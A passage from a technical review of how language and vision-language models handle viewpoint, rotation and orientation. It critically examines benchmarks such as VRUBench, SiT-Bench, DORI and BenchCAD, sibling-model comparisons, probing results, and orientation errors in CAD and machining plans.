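If that result is sound, the models' low viewpoint scores are much weaker evidence that they lack grounding. These people are grounded on any account, since they have bodies and eyes and have spent their lives turning round in rooms. If they can't answer a question, a model's failure on the same question can't show that the model lacks a connection to the world. Pan and colleagues argue that descriptions of this length overload verbal working memory, and predict that people and models would do much better with room to write notes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain from writing out steps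 fits that prediction, but Qwen2.5-7B's loss does not.

The task was especially hard because the sample favoured difficult questions and a skipped question counted as wrong. Even so, a score of exactly zero is suspicious, because the sample included the yes/no questions. People presumably tried to answer these, since according to the paper they skipped only conversions between viewpoints and questions with several events. If ten people each guessed at one yes/no question, the chance that all ten would be wrong is 1 in 1,024. The paper doesn't report how many yes/no questions people saw, but a fault in the questions or the scoring is a serious possibility, and it would also have lowered the models' scores.

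People can change viewpoint from some kinds of text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues printed a layout as an array of characters and asked participants to imagine standing beside one object, facing another, and pointing to a third. Participants scored 75%, and the best model, GPT-4V, scored 67.5%. The participants probably succeeded because they could look back at the layout instead of holding it in mind. The human result from MentalMap is therefore better evidence about long verbal descriptions than about viewpoint. It is not evidence about mental rotation either, because Pan and colleagues left the "rotation" task out of the human sample.

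### Repairing small models with more text

If failures on the grid came from a lack of pictures or a body, more text should not fix them. Sidhu and Hockenmaier tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the small models. They generated 3,000 training examples for each task and trained the model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their first attempts made navigation worse, but most scores rose sharply once they added worked solutions that showed the heading after each move.

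| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following a flat route, turning directions | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Following a three-dimensional route, turning directions | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Describing a path, turning directions | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Converting a compass route | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Describing a path, fixed directions | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The model overtook GPT-4o at following routes, even though GPT-4o had been trained on images and the model had never been given any. Its original failures must have come largely from too little practice at keeping track of a heading. A program can supply much of this practice by writing out the steps, and the program has no more contact with the world than the model does.

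The gains may not carry over to other kinds of question, because the test questions came from the same generator as the training examples. Usable grounding requires success with unfamiliar cases. The score for describing paths with fixed directions also fell. The model may have started rotating its frame of reference when it should have kept it fixed, replacing one habit with another instead of learning to choose between frames.

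Sidhu and Hockenmaier also trained FlanT5, a much older model with fewer than a billion parameters. It scored 0.95 on describing paths with turning directions, ahead of GPT-4o's 0.67. Its results for following routes are less certain, because one table lists 0.80 for flat routes and another lists 0.30.

### Matching the errors to causes

The earlier analysis of rotation errors proposed four causes: lack of anchoring, mismatched conventions, losing track of state, and habit. Lack of anchoring can't explain these errors, because the questions and answers are all in words. Each of the other three fits some of the errors.

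| Error | Best-fitting cause | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps follow the fixed grid | Habit | Qwen2.5-7B got 24% of two-step routes right, close to the 20% expected from never turning |
| Accuracy falls as turns accumulate | Lost track of state | GPT-4o fell from 100% on one step to 44% on four |
| The nearer block is "behind" the other | Mismatched convention | None, though it was many models' main error |
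| Depth treated as height | Mismatched convention | None |
| A person lying face up, head north, has their left to the west | Habit | None |
| Nearly every direction wrong | Unclear, possibly scoring | DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 1.1% when converting to compass directions |

On the grid, it was mostly the smaller models that treated depth as height. One correctly wrote that it was facing negative y, so smaller y values were in front of it, but then compared its y coordinate with the block's and concluded that the block was above it. In some software y does point up, but the prompt had stated that z did. Another answer placed a block both below and above the viewer. Stating the axes should prevent errors caused by confusing conventions, so these models may also have been following a habit.

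It is hard to tell whether an error comes from habit or from losing track of state, because a model that has lost its heading can fall back on the usual orientation. GPT-4o's turn from west to east fits both explanations. It happened on a long route, where a model is more likely to lose track, and the wrong answer was the one that fixed directions would give. Starting from the south-west, as suggested earlier for the bracket, would help here too, since only habit should pull the errors towards the standard grid.

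None of the three 2026 tests includes a model released that autumn. Given Gemini 3 Pro's scores, the basic grid tasks are probably too easy to tell the newest models apart. The gap between frames of reference seems to have lasted longer in tests that use pictures. *4MT-VLM* (September 2026) notes that recent tests of vision-language models keep finding a gap in performance between egocentric and allocentric questions. One of those tests covered 43 models and found a strong bias towards the egocentric view. People were 91% accurate on the same tasks.

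The 2026 text-only tests show how often models lose track of direction when a walker turns, but none of them reports how often a model describes a turned object as its own mirror image. The rate of that error in the bracket question, where the model answers that the short arm points north, is therefore still unmeasured.

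## Models trained with and without images, compared on the same questions

The grid, room and house tests compare models from many developers, so a gap between two scores could have many causes. A narrower design gives the same text-only questions to a language model and to a vision-language model of about the same size from the same family. If the vision-language model scores higher, its training on images may have taught it something about space that it can use when reading.

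### Why siblings differ in more than images

Developers often make a vision-language model by training an existing language model further. The extra training adds pictures and more text, including captions that state where things are. The vision-language model usually comes out later than the original, after the developer has improved its data and methods. It is also tuned separately, which affects how it reasons and how often it answers "unknown". Any of these changes could raise its score on a written question.

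Most of the comparisons below use Alibaba's Qwen models. The technical reports for Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, Qwen2.5-VL, appeared in December 2024 and February 2025. Those for Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL appeared in May and November 2025. A difference in scores between Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL may therefore partly reflect six months of general progress.

### Turning on the spot

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, built a test called VRUBench. Each question puts the reader in a room, facing one object. It then lists left or right turns of 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°, names the object in view after each turn except the last, and asks what is in view at the end. The reader can face only four directions, with one object in each. If the last turn leads to a direction the reader has not yet faced, the correct answer is "unknown".

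In one example, the reader starts facing a plate, in a direction we can call north. The reader makes a quarter turn left and sees a faucet to the west, then a half turn right and sees a wardrobe to the east. After a full turn and another quarter turn left, the reader faces north again, so the answer is the plate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown".

VRUBench can't detect confusion between left and right. A model that swapped left and right would put the faucet in the east and the wardrobe in the west, but the last turn would still bring it back to the plate. It could score 100% with a mirror image of every room. The test measures whether a model adds up turns and keeps track of what is at each heading.

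The full set has 19,591 questions with two to five turns. Twenty master's students answered a sample of 10,000, with two students on each question, and made no mistakes, so people can track turns from a few lines of text. In MentalMap, however, people scored zero on viewpoint questions about long descriptions of whole houses.

| Average accuracy on VRUBench | Language model | Image-trained sibling |
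|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.9% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 53.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B, step-by-step reasoning | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3, 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 52.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3, 32B, step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% | 96.6% |

Yang and colleagues write that the image-trained models "consistently outperform" the language models, but the language model scored higher in two of these eight comparisons. In one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained only on text, beat its image-trained counterpart by 13 points. Among models answering without reasoning, it had one of the best scores in the study, higher than every other Qwen model and within about three points of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 75.9%.

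The low scores need a baseline, because some rules that ignore rotation do fairly well on this test. If all the angles are equally likely, two-fifths of the turns are 0° or 360° and leave the view unchanged, so always naming the last object seen would be right about 40% of the time. Always answering "unknown" would be right on nearly half of the two-turn questions and about a quarter of the five-turn ones.

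| Accuracy by number of turns | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" (calculated) | 48% | 38% | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Always the last object seen (calculated) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 61% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 81% | 64% | 49% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 98% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

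Qwen3-8B scores close to a rule that always names the last object seen, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores close to one that always answers "unknown". A model can match a rule's score without following the rule, but neither score is evidence that the model tracks its heading. Qwen3-VL-8B does clearly better than both rules. So at 8B, the model trained with images shows some ability to track its heading, while the language model shows none when it answers directly.

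The largest gap, 58.0% against 96.6%, is harder to interpret. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 81% on two turns to 39% on five, and on four and five turns it was lower than when the model answered directly. Yang and colleagues cut off the reasoning after 1,024 tokens and made the model answer. A model that needs more text for longer questions would reach that limit and show this decline. They do not report how many answers the limit affected.

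In the paper's printed examples, the two models reasoned differently about a question made up of half turns. Qwen3-8B reused its answer from an earlier identical turn from the same object, while Qwen3-VL-8B assigned an angle to each heading and added up the turns. Both were correct. On another question, Qwen3-8B correctly answered "unknown", while Qwen3-VL-8B suggested a heater, which the question never mentions.

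### Looking for the heading inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for the heading in the models' internal activity. They recorded the activity at the end of each turn's description and, for each layer, trained a set of probes to predict the turn's direction (left or right), its angle, and the heading after all the turns so far.

The probes read the direction and the angle with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because both appear in the text just before the probed position. The model has to work out the heading, and the probes read it poorly in every layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on the heading rose through the first 20 of 28 layers and then fell.

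The paper concludes that image-trained models encode the heading better than language models do. But the curves it plots side by side come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older Meta model with the lowest score in the test, 18.9%. The difference between the curves could come from the models' family or age rather than from image training. An appendix adds probe results for Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model from the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but describes them only as consistent with the others.

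The probes were also linear, so each could only take a weighted sum of the activity. More flexible probes decoded the heading better in all the models, but the order of the models stayed the same. The models therefore contain some information about the heading that linear probes miss.

To find out which parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the answer, the researchers turned to its attention heads. These are small components, 784 of them in this model, that each control which earlier tokens feed into the current one. The method, called path patching, starts from a question and a copy of it in which the last turn goes the other way. The researchers ran both, then replaced the activity of a single head with its activity from the copy and held the other components fixed. They measured how far this moved the model towards the copy's answer:

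effect = (g_swapped − g_original) ÷ (g_copy − g_original),

where g is how much more strongly the model favours the original answer than the copy's answer. An effect of 0 means that the head makes no difference, and 1 means that it accounts for the whole change.

Only a few attention heads had a sizeable effect, nearly all of them in the last eight layers. One attends to every possible answer in the question. Two others attend mainly to the answer the model then gives. Another attends to the word "unknown" and its Chinese equivalent, but not to unrelated words that the researchers told the model to use in its place.

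Switching off that last head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. By the calculation above, "unknown" is the correct answer to only about 35% of the questions. Many of this model's errors may therefore come from a bias towards "unknown" rather than from mistakes about direction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the tuning that teaches models to express uncertainty. Sibling models often differ in that kind of tuning.

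They attribute the remaining errors to a failure of linking, in which the model has the heading but doesn't connect it to the object seen there. Their evidence is indirect. The probes read the heading poorly, so the model may instead be linking objects to a wrong heading, which would produce the same mistakes. It would help to measure how often the model still answers wrongly when a probe reads the heading correctly.

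The heads turned out to be a good place to intervene. Yang and colleagues trained only the 32 most influential heads on about 20,000 new questions from the same generator, and compared this with training the whole model.

| Accuracy | Before | 32 heads trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VRUBench | 37.6% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VRUBench | 48.7% | 78.7% | 96.3% |
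| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, viewpoint questions with pictures | 44.8% | 48.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general reasoning (BBH) | 49.2% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

Training the whole model gave the highest VRUBench scores but damaged its general reasoning, while training only the heads left general reasoning almost unchanged. Both methods used only text and added at least 30 points on VRUBench, compared with about 7 from image training at the same model size. Both models had already been trained on images, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on text would gain as much. But it does make a lack of images an unlikely explanation for low scores. The text training helped only slightly on viewpoint questions with pictures, where the 7B model gained at most 3.6 points.

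### Written descriptions of photographed scenes

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, presents a broader test called SiT-Bench. Its 3,892 questions use written descriptions instead of pictures and cover 17 kinds of task, from finding a route across a floor plan to judging how a hand holds an object. People scored 74.4%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%. Guessing would score 27.3%.

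| Average accuracy on SiT-Bench | Language model | Image-trained sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 34.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 42.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B, step-by-step reasoning | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 45.0% | 45.7% |

The gaps here are much smaller than on VRUBench, and the language model is ahead at 7B. With reasoning, the two 8B models differ by about 24 questions out of 3,892. Guo and colleagues think training on millions of images builds spatial knowledge into how a model handles words. If so, the language model can make up nearly all of the difference by writing out its steps.

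In an appendix, the paper checks the effect of model age by testing a later text-only release of the 4B language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It scored 36.6%, which closes about half of the gap between the original Qwen3-4B and its image-trained counterpart.

Reasoning shrank the gap at 8B on both tests, but on VRUBench it more than doubled the gap at 32B. Token limits on reasoning may be part of the reason, since SiT-Bench allowed 8,192 tokens and VRUBench only 1,024. But Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 88 seconds of reasoning per SiT-Bench question, and Qwen3-8B averaged 17. If the extra time reflects longer reasoning, a tight limit should have hurt the image-trained models more. Tuning is another possible cause. Guo and colleagues list separate "Thinking" versions of the Qwen3-VL models, whereas Qwen3-8B is one model with a reasoning mode. A version tuned for reasoning could do better at long sequences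 of rotations for reasons unrelated to images.

SiT-Bench has problems of its own, because vision-language models wrote the descriptions. One sample question asks whether a maroon car gets closer to a white one if it drives five metres north. The description of one view states that the maroon car, "if moved five meters north, would shift closer" to where the white car is waiting, and Gemini 3 Pro quoted that passage to confirm its answer. This question got through even though the group had used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to remove questions that gave away their answers, and people had reviewed the rest. The benchmark has 500 questions of this type, and Gemini 3 Flash beat people on them by 92.8% to 83.0%. If many of the descriptions contain the answer, scores on those questions partly measure reading.

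A model can also reach the correct answer through mistaken reasoning. Another sample question asks where a whiteboard is for someone standing at a desk and facing some shelves. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned as if the person were at the shelves, facing the desk, but its answer, "left", was marked correct because it matched the key.

The human score may not be comparable with the models' scores. The instructions told participants that they would see images and should rely on their "visual perception". If they did see the images, their 74.4% measures how well people judge scenes by sight, while the models had to work from descriptions.

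The 100 questions labelled "pure mental rotation" involve less rotation than the label suggests, though they look most relevant to the bracket. People scored 68% on them and Gemini 3 Flash scored 45%, while guessing would score 25%. Each question gives a description of a LEGO model and four more descriptions, and asks which of the four shows the model from a stated side. In the printed sample, only the correct option mentions the saw blade from the first description, so the question can be answered without rotating anything. Gemini 3 Pro chose that option because it mentioned the saw blade.

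Image training made no clear difference on these questions. Qwen3-8B and its image-trained counterpart both scored 24% when they answered directly, and 27% and 28% respectively with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36% without image training, and GPT-4o scored 37% with it. With 100 questions, gaps of a few points can't be distinguished from chance.

### How much of the gap comes from images

Sidhu and Hockenmaier also compared sibling models and found no consistent gain from image training on their grid tasks. An older study, *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024), did find a gain on SpatialEval, a test with questions about maps, mazes, grids of animals and real photographs. Each question was given in words, as a picture, or both ways. When the questions came only in words, most of the image-trained models beat the language models they were built on.

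These are the most closely matched pairs of models in any of these studies, because developers made the image-trained models by further training the same language models. Age and original training data therefore explain less of the difference. However, the further training also included more text and new instructions. SpatialEval has no questions about rotating an object, and the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

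SpatialEval also suggests that the image-trained models made little use of the pictures. Given only a picture, they rarely beat the language models they were built on, given only text. On the grid task, the language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an image-trained model built on it, scored 47.1% from the picture. Removing the picture from questions that had both text and a picture raised a larger LLaVA model's grid score by 20.1 points. The image-trained models had learned something that helped them answer spatial questions from text, but adding a picture often lowered their scores.

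The Qwen results are consistent with the idea that age may explain part of the difference between siblings. On VRUBench, the image-trained Qwen2.5 models scored 7 points higher than their text-only siblings at one size and 13 points lower at another, while the image-trained Qwen3 models scored 15 to 18 points higher when answering directly. On SiT-Bench, the differences ranged from −2 to +3 points for Qwen2.5 and were about +4 for Qwen3. On both tests the advantage is larger for Qwen3, whose siblings' reports were published further apart. Two generations are too few to rule out other explanations, such as better image training in Qwen3-VL.

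A cleaner experiment would take three copies of one language model and give each the same amount of further training and the same tuning afterwards. One copy would train on pictures with their captions, another on the captions alone, and the third on ordinary text. Comparing the first two copies would show what the pictures add, and comparing the last two would show what the captions add. None of the comparisons described here separates these effects. The Apertus models would be a good starting point because their data and code are open.

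The questions would need to change as well. A model that swaps left and right throughout gets full marks on VRUBench, and a model can get credit on the LEGO questions in SiT-Bench by matching words. Neither set of questions would show whether the copy trained on images is any better at telling a bracket from its mirror image.

### Judging orientation in pictures

If images teach models about orientation, image-trained models should judge it well when they can see the object. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of stacked boxes and cans. In one task, models see two views of the same stack, 90° or 180° apart, and must count the objects visible in one view but not in the other.

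| Stack seen from 90° away | Typed number | Choice of five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 35.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | – | 20.0% |

People were only a few points ahead of the best model when they had to type an exact number, but when they chose among five pictures, they were almost always right and GPT 5.4 was close to guessing. People seem to have known which objects were hidden but often miscounted them, so choosing among pictures is probably the better measure of rotation. The models were far behind people on that measure, although newer versions of all three models have since come out.

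In the same study, people counted all the objects in a stack correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the best model. Giving each object its own colour, so that the edges were easy to see, raised the accuracy of three of the models only from about 15% to between 21% and 25%. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from something other than telling the objects apart.

Spatial-IQ also compares Qwen2.5-VL-3B with VLA-0, a robot-control model built by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B further on recordings of robot movements. VLA-0 counted objects correctly 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the original. The further training did not help this small model on the 90° rotation task, where it scored 22.0% when typing a number, compared with 25.7% for the original.

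Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, tested orientation more directly with DORI, a benchmark of 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 pictures. Some questions are coarse, such as whether a car faces towards or away from the camera, and others require an angle. The best averages among 24 image-trained models were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the finer ones, compared with about 26% and 17% for random guessing. Scores were about 30% lower for working out a rotation than for judging a still object's pose, and about 25% lower when a question took another object's point of view.

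DORI's scores also depend on more than skill. GPT-4o had the best result on the finer questions, 45.0%, but scored 19.0% on the coarse ones, which is worse than guessing. A model that can estimate an angle should also be able to identify roughly which way the object faces, so some of its errors may have other causes, such as a tendency to pick one option. Fourteen experts who answered a sample of 700 questions reached up to 92%, about 20 points ahead of the best commercial model tested alongside them. The questions in this comparison had only three options, which made them easier for the models too.

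Models did especially badly on questions about whether and how an object departs from its usual pose. Guessing would get 34.8% of the coarse questions right, but the two Qwen3 models in the study, which are among the strongest open models, got 6.4% and 7.0%. Scores that far below chance mean the models were wrong in a consistent way. They may have treated every pictured object as the right way up, which would be a default-orientation error made even though the picture showed the object's actual orientation.

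Tasnim and colleagues blame the training of most of these models' vision encoders, which learn as CLIP does, from captions that seldom mention which way an object is turned. Such training rewards an encoder for ignoring orientation. In support of this, further training on 27,000 DORI questions raised a small Qwen model's scores on held-out questions by about 40 points, so the model could get orientation from the pictures once it was trained to.

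The models also did much better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. A face shows which way a person is turned, and a model can learn this cue without working out any geometry. A bracket has no face or natural front, so it belongs with the objects on which image-trained models do worst.

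## Errors when models design, draw and assemble real objects

When a model writes a machining plan, a design file or a command for a robot, the kinds of errors that lose marks in the tests described so far can produce a wrong part or a collision. The directions in the model's answer also have to match the axes of one particular machine or program, so a lack of anchoring could cause errors here that it could not cause in written questions. Most of the documented errors seem to have other causes, though, and for most of them people have described the error without measuring how often it occurs.

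### Planning how to machine a brass part

Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, asked leading models how to make a small brass part on a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool, and a milling machine, which spins the tool. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has machined prototype rocket engine parts. The part is a thin rod, more than ten times as long as it is wide. It has threaded holes and two flat areas cut into the round surface near one end, and a hole near the other end that runs across the rod at right angles to the threaded ones. All the models had trained on images, and they received the part's dimensions and a picture of it.

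Most of the models failed before they got to the plan. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro missed the flats or the holes, or added holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four, so Karvonen used its plans to look for errors that poor visual perception could not explain.

One of these errors involves a rotation. Gemini often suggested holding the rod in a collet block, which has flat sides and grips a round rod at one end. A machinist can clamp the block in a vise on any of its sides, and so turn the rod by exact quarter turns. Gemini's plan was to grip one end, machine the flats and threaded holes at the other, then turn the block 90° in the vise and drill the cross-hole. The angle is correct, but the cross-hole belongs at the end that the block is gripping. With x measured along the rod, the quarter turn takes (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y), so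 x doesn't change and the site of the hole stays inside the block. The machinist would have to take the rod out and grip it somewhere else to drill the hole.

Losing track of state fits best among the four causes of rotation errors, because the plan accounts for the rod's angle but not for which part of the rod the clamp covers. Habit may also be the cause, since turning a collet block is the standard way to drill holes at right angles, and a model could repeat that advice without checking whether it works for this rod.

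Most of the other mistakes had nothing to do with rotation. Gemini overlooked the risk that such a thin rod would bend or vibrate against the tool. It planned to cut a square shoulder right beside the clamp, where a standard turning tool can't reach, and it chose drills too wide to fit next to a thicker section of the rod. Karvonen blames a lack of data, because machinists mostly teach their methods in person and seldom write them down. For example, Karvonen would start with a bar four times as thick as the finished rod and cut it down in one deep pass, so that the thick bar supports the metal during the cut, while textbooks usually recommend several light passes.

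Karvonen's account covers one part and one expert's judgement of the plans, and the only count it gives is Gemini's one attempt in four. It is good evidence that these mistakes happen, but it can't show how common they are on other parts.

In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer who signs as Andy tested later models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The models worked from engineering drawings of two other parts and listed the lathe operations in a fixed format, which a program scored on 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. They usually put the operations in the right order. Andy also offered them a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to hold it by, and every model rejected it every time. But no model produced a workable plan for the harder part. The models confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one and forgot steps they had handled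 correctly elsewhere. Asking them to review their own plans didn't raise their scores.

Andy's test could not have caught Gemini's mistake with the clamp, because a lathe makes round parts, which look the same at any rotation about their long axis. The only error on Andy's list that involves handedness is a choice of tool. A right-handed turning tool normally cuts with its left edge, but some plans involved pushing its right edge into the metal where a machinist would have used a grooving tool.

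### Parts written as code

In computer-aided design (CAD), an engineer can define a part with a program. Many tests use CadQuery, a set of Python commands for building solids. A typical program draws an outline on a plane, extrudes it (pushes it out into a solid) and cuts holes. The description of the part and the program are both text, so a model trained only on text can attempt the whole task.

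*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 600 parts twice, once by its shape and once as a list of construction steps. The researchers ran the programs that models wrote from these descriptions and scored the overlap between the model's part and the correct one, which is the volume they share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. The table gives results for the shape descriptions.

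| Model | Trained on images? | Overlap, simple parts | Overlap, complex parts | Failed programs, simple parts | Failed programs, complex parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.23 | 11% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 0.54 | 0.25 | 20% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 0.54 | 0.17 | 13% | 69% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which never trained on images, did as well as Claude on simple parts. It fell behind on complex parts, but the overlap scores there are less reliable because they include only the programs that ran, fewer than a third of the total. Overlap scores also don't distinguish a wrong shape from the right shape facing the wrong way.

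In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated errors in shape from errors in orientation. They gave models four pictures of a part and asked for a program that would build it in the orientation shown. They scored each part as built, then tried all 24 orientations that 90-degree turns can produce and kept the best score. A large gain from turning the part means that the shape was roughly right but the orientation was wrong. They report the gains for GPT-4o grouped by the plane on which the correct program starts.

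| Starting plane | Parts | Average gain in overlap |
|---|---|---|
| XY (flat on the table) | 70 | 0.05 |
| XZ (upright) | 40 | 0.23 |
| YZ (upright) | 54 | 0.21 |

Some gain is inevitable, because the best of 24 scores can't be lower than the first one. But the gain was more than four times as large for parts that start on an upright plane, and that gain is large compared with GPT-4o's average overlap of about 0.19 on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues point out that most published programs start on the XY plane, so models may default to it even when the pictures show a different orientation. If so, GPT-4o made a default-orientation error even though it had pictures of the part.

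The 24 turns include no reflections, so this method counts a mirror-image part as a wrong shape. Also trying the cube's other 24 symmetries, which involve a reflection, would show how often a model builds the mirror image of the requested part.

BenchCAD also has 748 tasks that ask for a change to an existing program, most of them in plain words, such as turning the whole part by 90° about the x axis. A score of 1 means that the change is exactly right and 0 means no improvement. GPT-5.3 scored 0.865, GPT-4o scored 0.615 and the text-trained gpt-oss-120b scored 0.561. Adding a picture of the original part to the instruction made little difference for most of the four OpenAI models tested this way. o3 gained about 7 points and the other three changed by no more than 2. When a picture of the finished part replaced the instruction, every model's score fell sharply, because a picture shows that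 a hole is wider but not that its radius is 5.85 mm.

In one mistake on these tasks, GPT-4o gave CadQuery's rotate command its two points in the wrong order. The command turns a part about the line from the first point to the second, so swapping the points reverses the line's direction and turns the part the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues found that older and smaller models made more of three kinds of error than recent large ones: mismatching conventions like this, choosing the wrong face, and changing nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 without step-by-step reasoning still returned the original program unchanged in 49% of its failures.

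It is harder to say what share of all design failures involve orientation or position. *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026) reports that correct parts in the wrong places were one of the two main kinds of error found in a check of machine-written training examples. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) includes a similar example, where the shape contradicts the arrangement in the description. But in *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), the main errors were missing or wrongly sized features, and the recurring problem with the L-bracket in its test was a disagreement about the depth of the base. None of these papers lists mirror images among the main errors, though a checker that looks only at sizes would miss them.

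Assemblies of several parts are harder for models than single parts. In *MUSE* (2026), a test with 106 assemblies and five checks on each, models did much better at writing code that ran than at getting the shapes, the structure and the joins between parts right. In *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a language model that read the programs judged that GPT-5.5 had kept the intended structure in 67% of assemblies and Claude Opus 4.8 in under 1%. But a model that looked at pictures of the results gave the two similar scores for structure, 2.96 and 2.70. Claude probably organised its programs in a way that the first judge marked down, so its score of under 1% is poor evidence that it misplaced the parts.

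### A hole that misses the arm

Dong and colleagues also list five failures that recurred while they developed their system. In one, an arm needs a hole for an axle, but the axle passes through solid metal.

The dimensions in this example are invented, but the steps follow their diagnosis. Suppose the arm is 10 mm thick, from y = 0 to y = 10, and the axle has a radius of 4 mm. The hole has to run along y, so the model chooses the XZ plane, which is perpendicular to y. It draws a circle there, extrudes it by 10 mm into a cylinder, and subtracts the cylinder from the arm.

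CadQuery extrudes along the plane's normal, the direction it treats as "out" of the plane. For the XZ plane this is the cross product of x and z:

(1, 0, 0) × (0, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 0).

The cylinder therefore extends from y = 0 to y = −10, right beside the arm. Subtracting it removes nothing, and the program runs without an error. The next step puts the axle where the hole should be, so the axle overlaps the arm by πr²L = π × 16 × 10, or about 503 mm³.

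A mismatched convention best explains this error. The model got the axis and position right, and only the sign was wrong. The XY and YZ planes have normals along positive z and positive x, so a model that applies a positive normal to all three planes will be wrong only on XZ. A lack of anchoring would not produce an error on just one plane.

The other explanations are weaker. A missing dimension might make the hole too shallow or too narrow, but it would not put the whole cylinder outside the arm. Ambiguous wording is also unlikely, since "a hole through the arm" doesn't mean a hole beside it. Ignorance of the process is harder to rule out, because the model may never have learned which way the XZ plane faces. Asking it separately would help. If it answers correctly and still writes the faulty program, it knows the rule but didn't apply it. Dong and colleagues don't count how often the failure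 occurred. People who write CadQuery programs can make the same mistake, though they would probably notice it on screen.

Ambiguous wording is a better explanation than poor spatial reasoning for a failure that Zhang and colleagues print in full. The part is a motor end cap, a wide disc (the flange) with a smaller raised disc on top. The instruction was to make a central hole of 20 mm radius "through the flange". Three of four leading models cut the hole before the step that adds the raised disc, so the disc covers one end of the hole. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of spatial reasoning, and the models could have lost track of how the solid grows from line to line. However, the instruction mentions only the flange, and the original program already had a narrower hole that the raised disc covered. A model that widened that hole and left the disc alone followed the instruction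 as written.

The scoring barely registers the difference. The unedited part already overlapped the target by 0.941, and the failed edit raised this to 0.961. The test awards the share of the remaining gap that an edit closes,

(0.961 − 0.941) ÷ (1 − 0.941) ≈ 0.34,

so a cap with a blocked hole earns about a third of the marks.

A model that follows a description correctly can still be marked wrong if the reference part is faulty. *CADSmith* (2026) uses 100 newly written reference parts because existing machine-made collections contained parts with wrong dimensions or misplaced features. Models can also make errors when the description is clear. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) describes a system that asks the user about unclear details before it designs anything. In a small number of its failures, the system asked the right question, got the right answer, and then assigned the value to the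 wrong axis.

### Axes on screens and in robots

A similar error can occur in flat drawings. In Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a common format for images written as code, y increases downwards from the top of the screen. Suppose a model draws our bracket in SVG from its map coordinates, with the long arm from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and the short arm from there to (1, 2). On the screen, the long arm runs down and the short arm goes right from its lower end, like a capital L. The original has its short arm at the top, so the drawing is its mirror image.

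The same mistake would only turn a drawing of a vase upside down, which anyone would notice. If a model then rotates the drawing by a half turn to put the top back at the top, a handed object is still mirrored. A recognisable drawing is therefore weak evidence about handedness, since a mirrored bicycle still looks like a bicycle even though its chain is on the wrong side.

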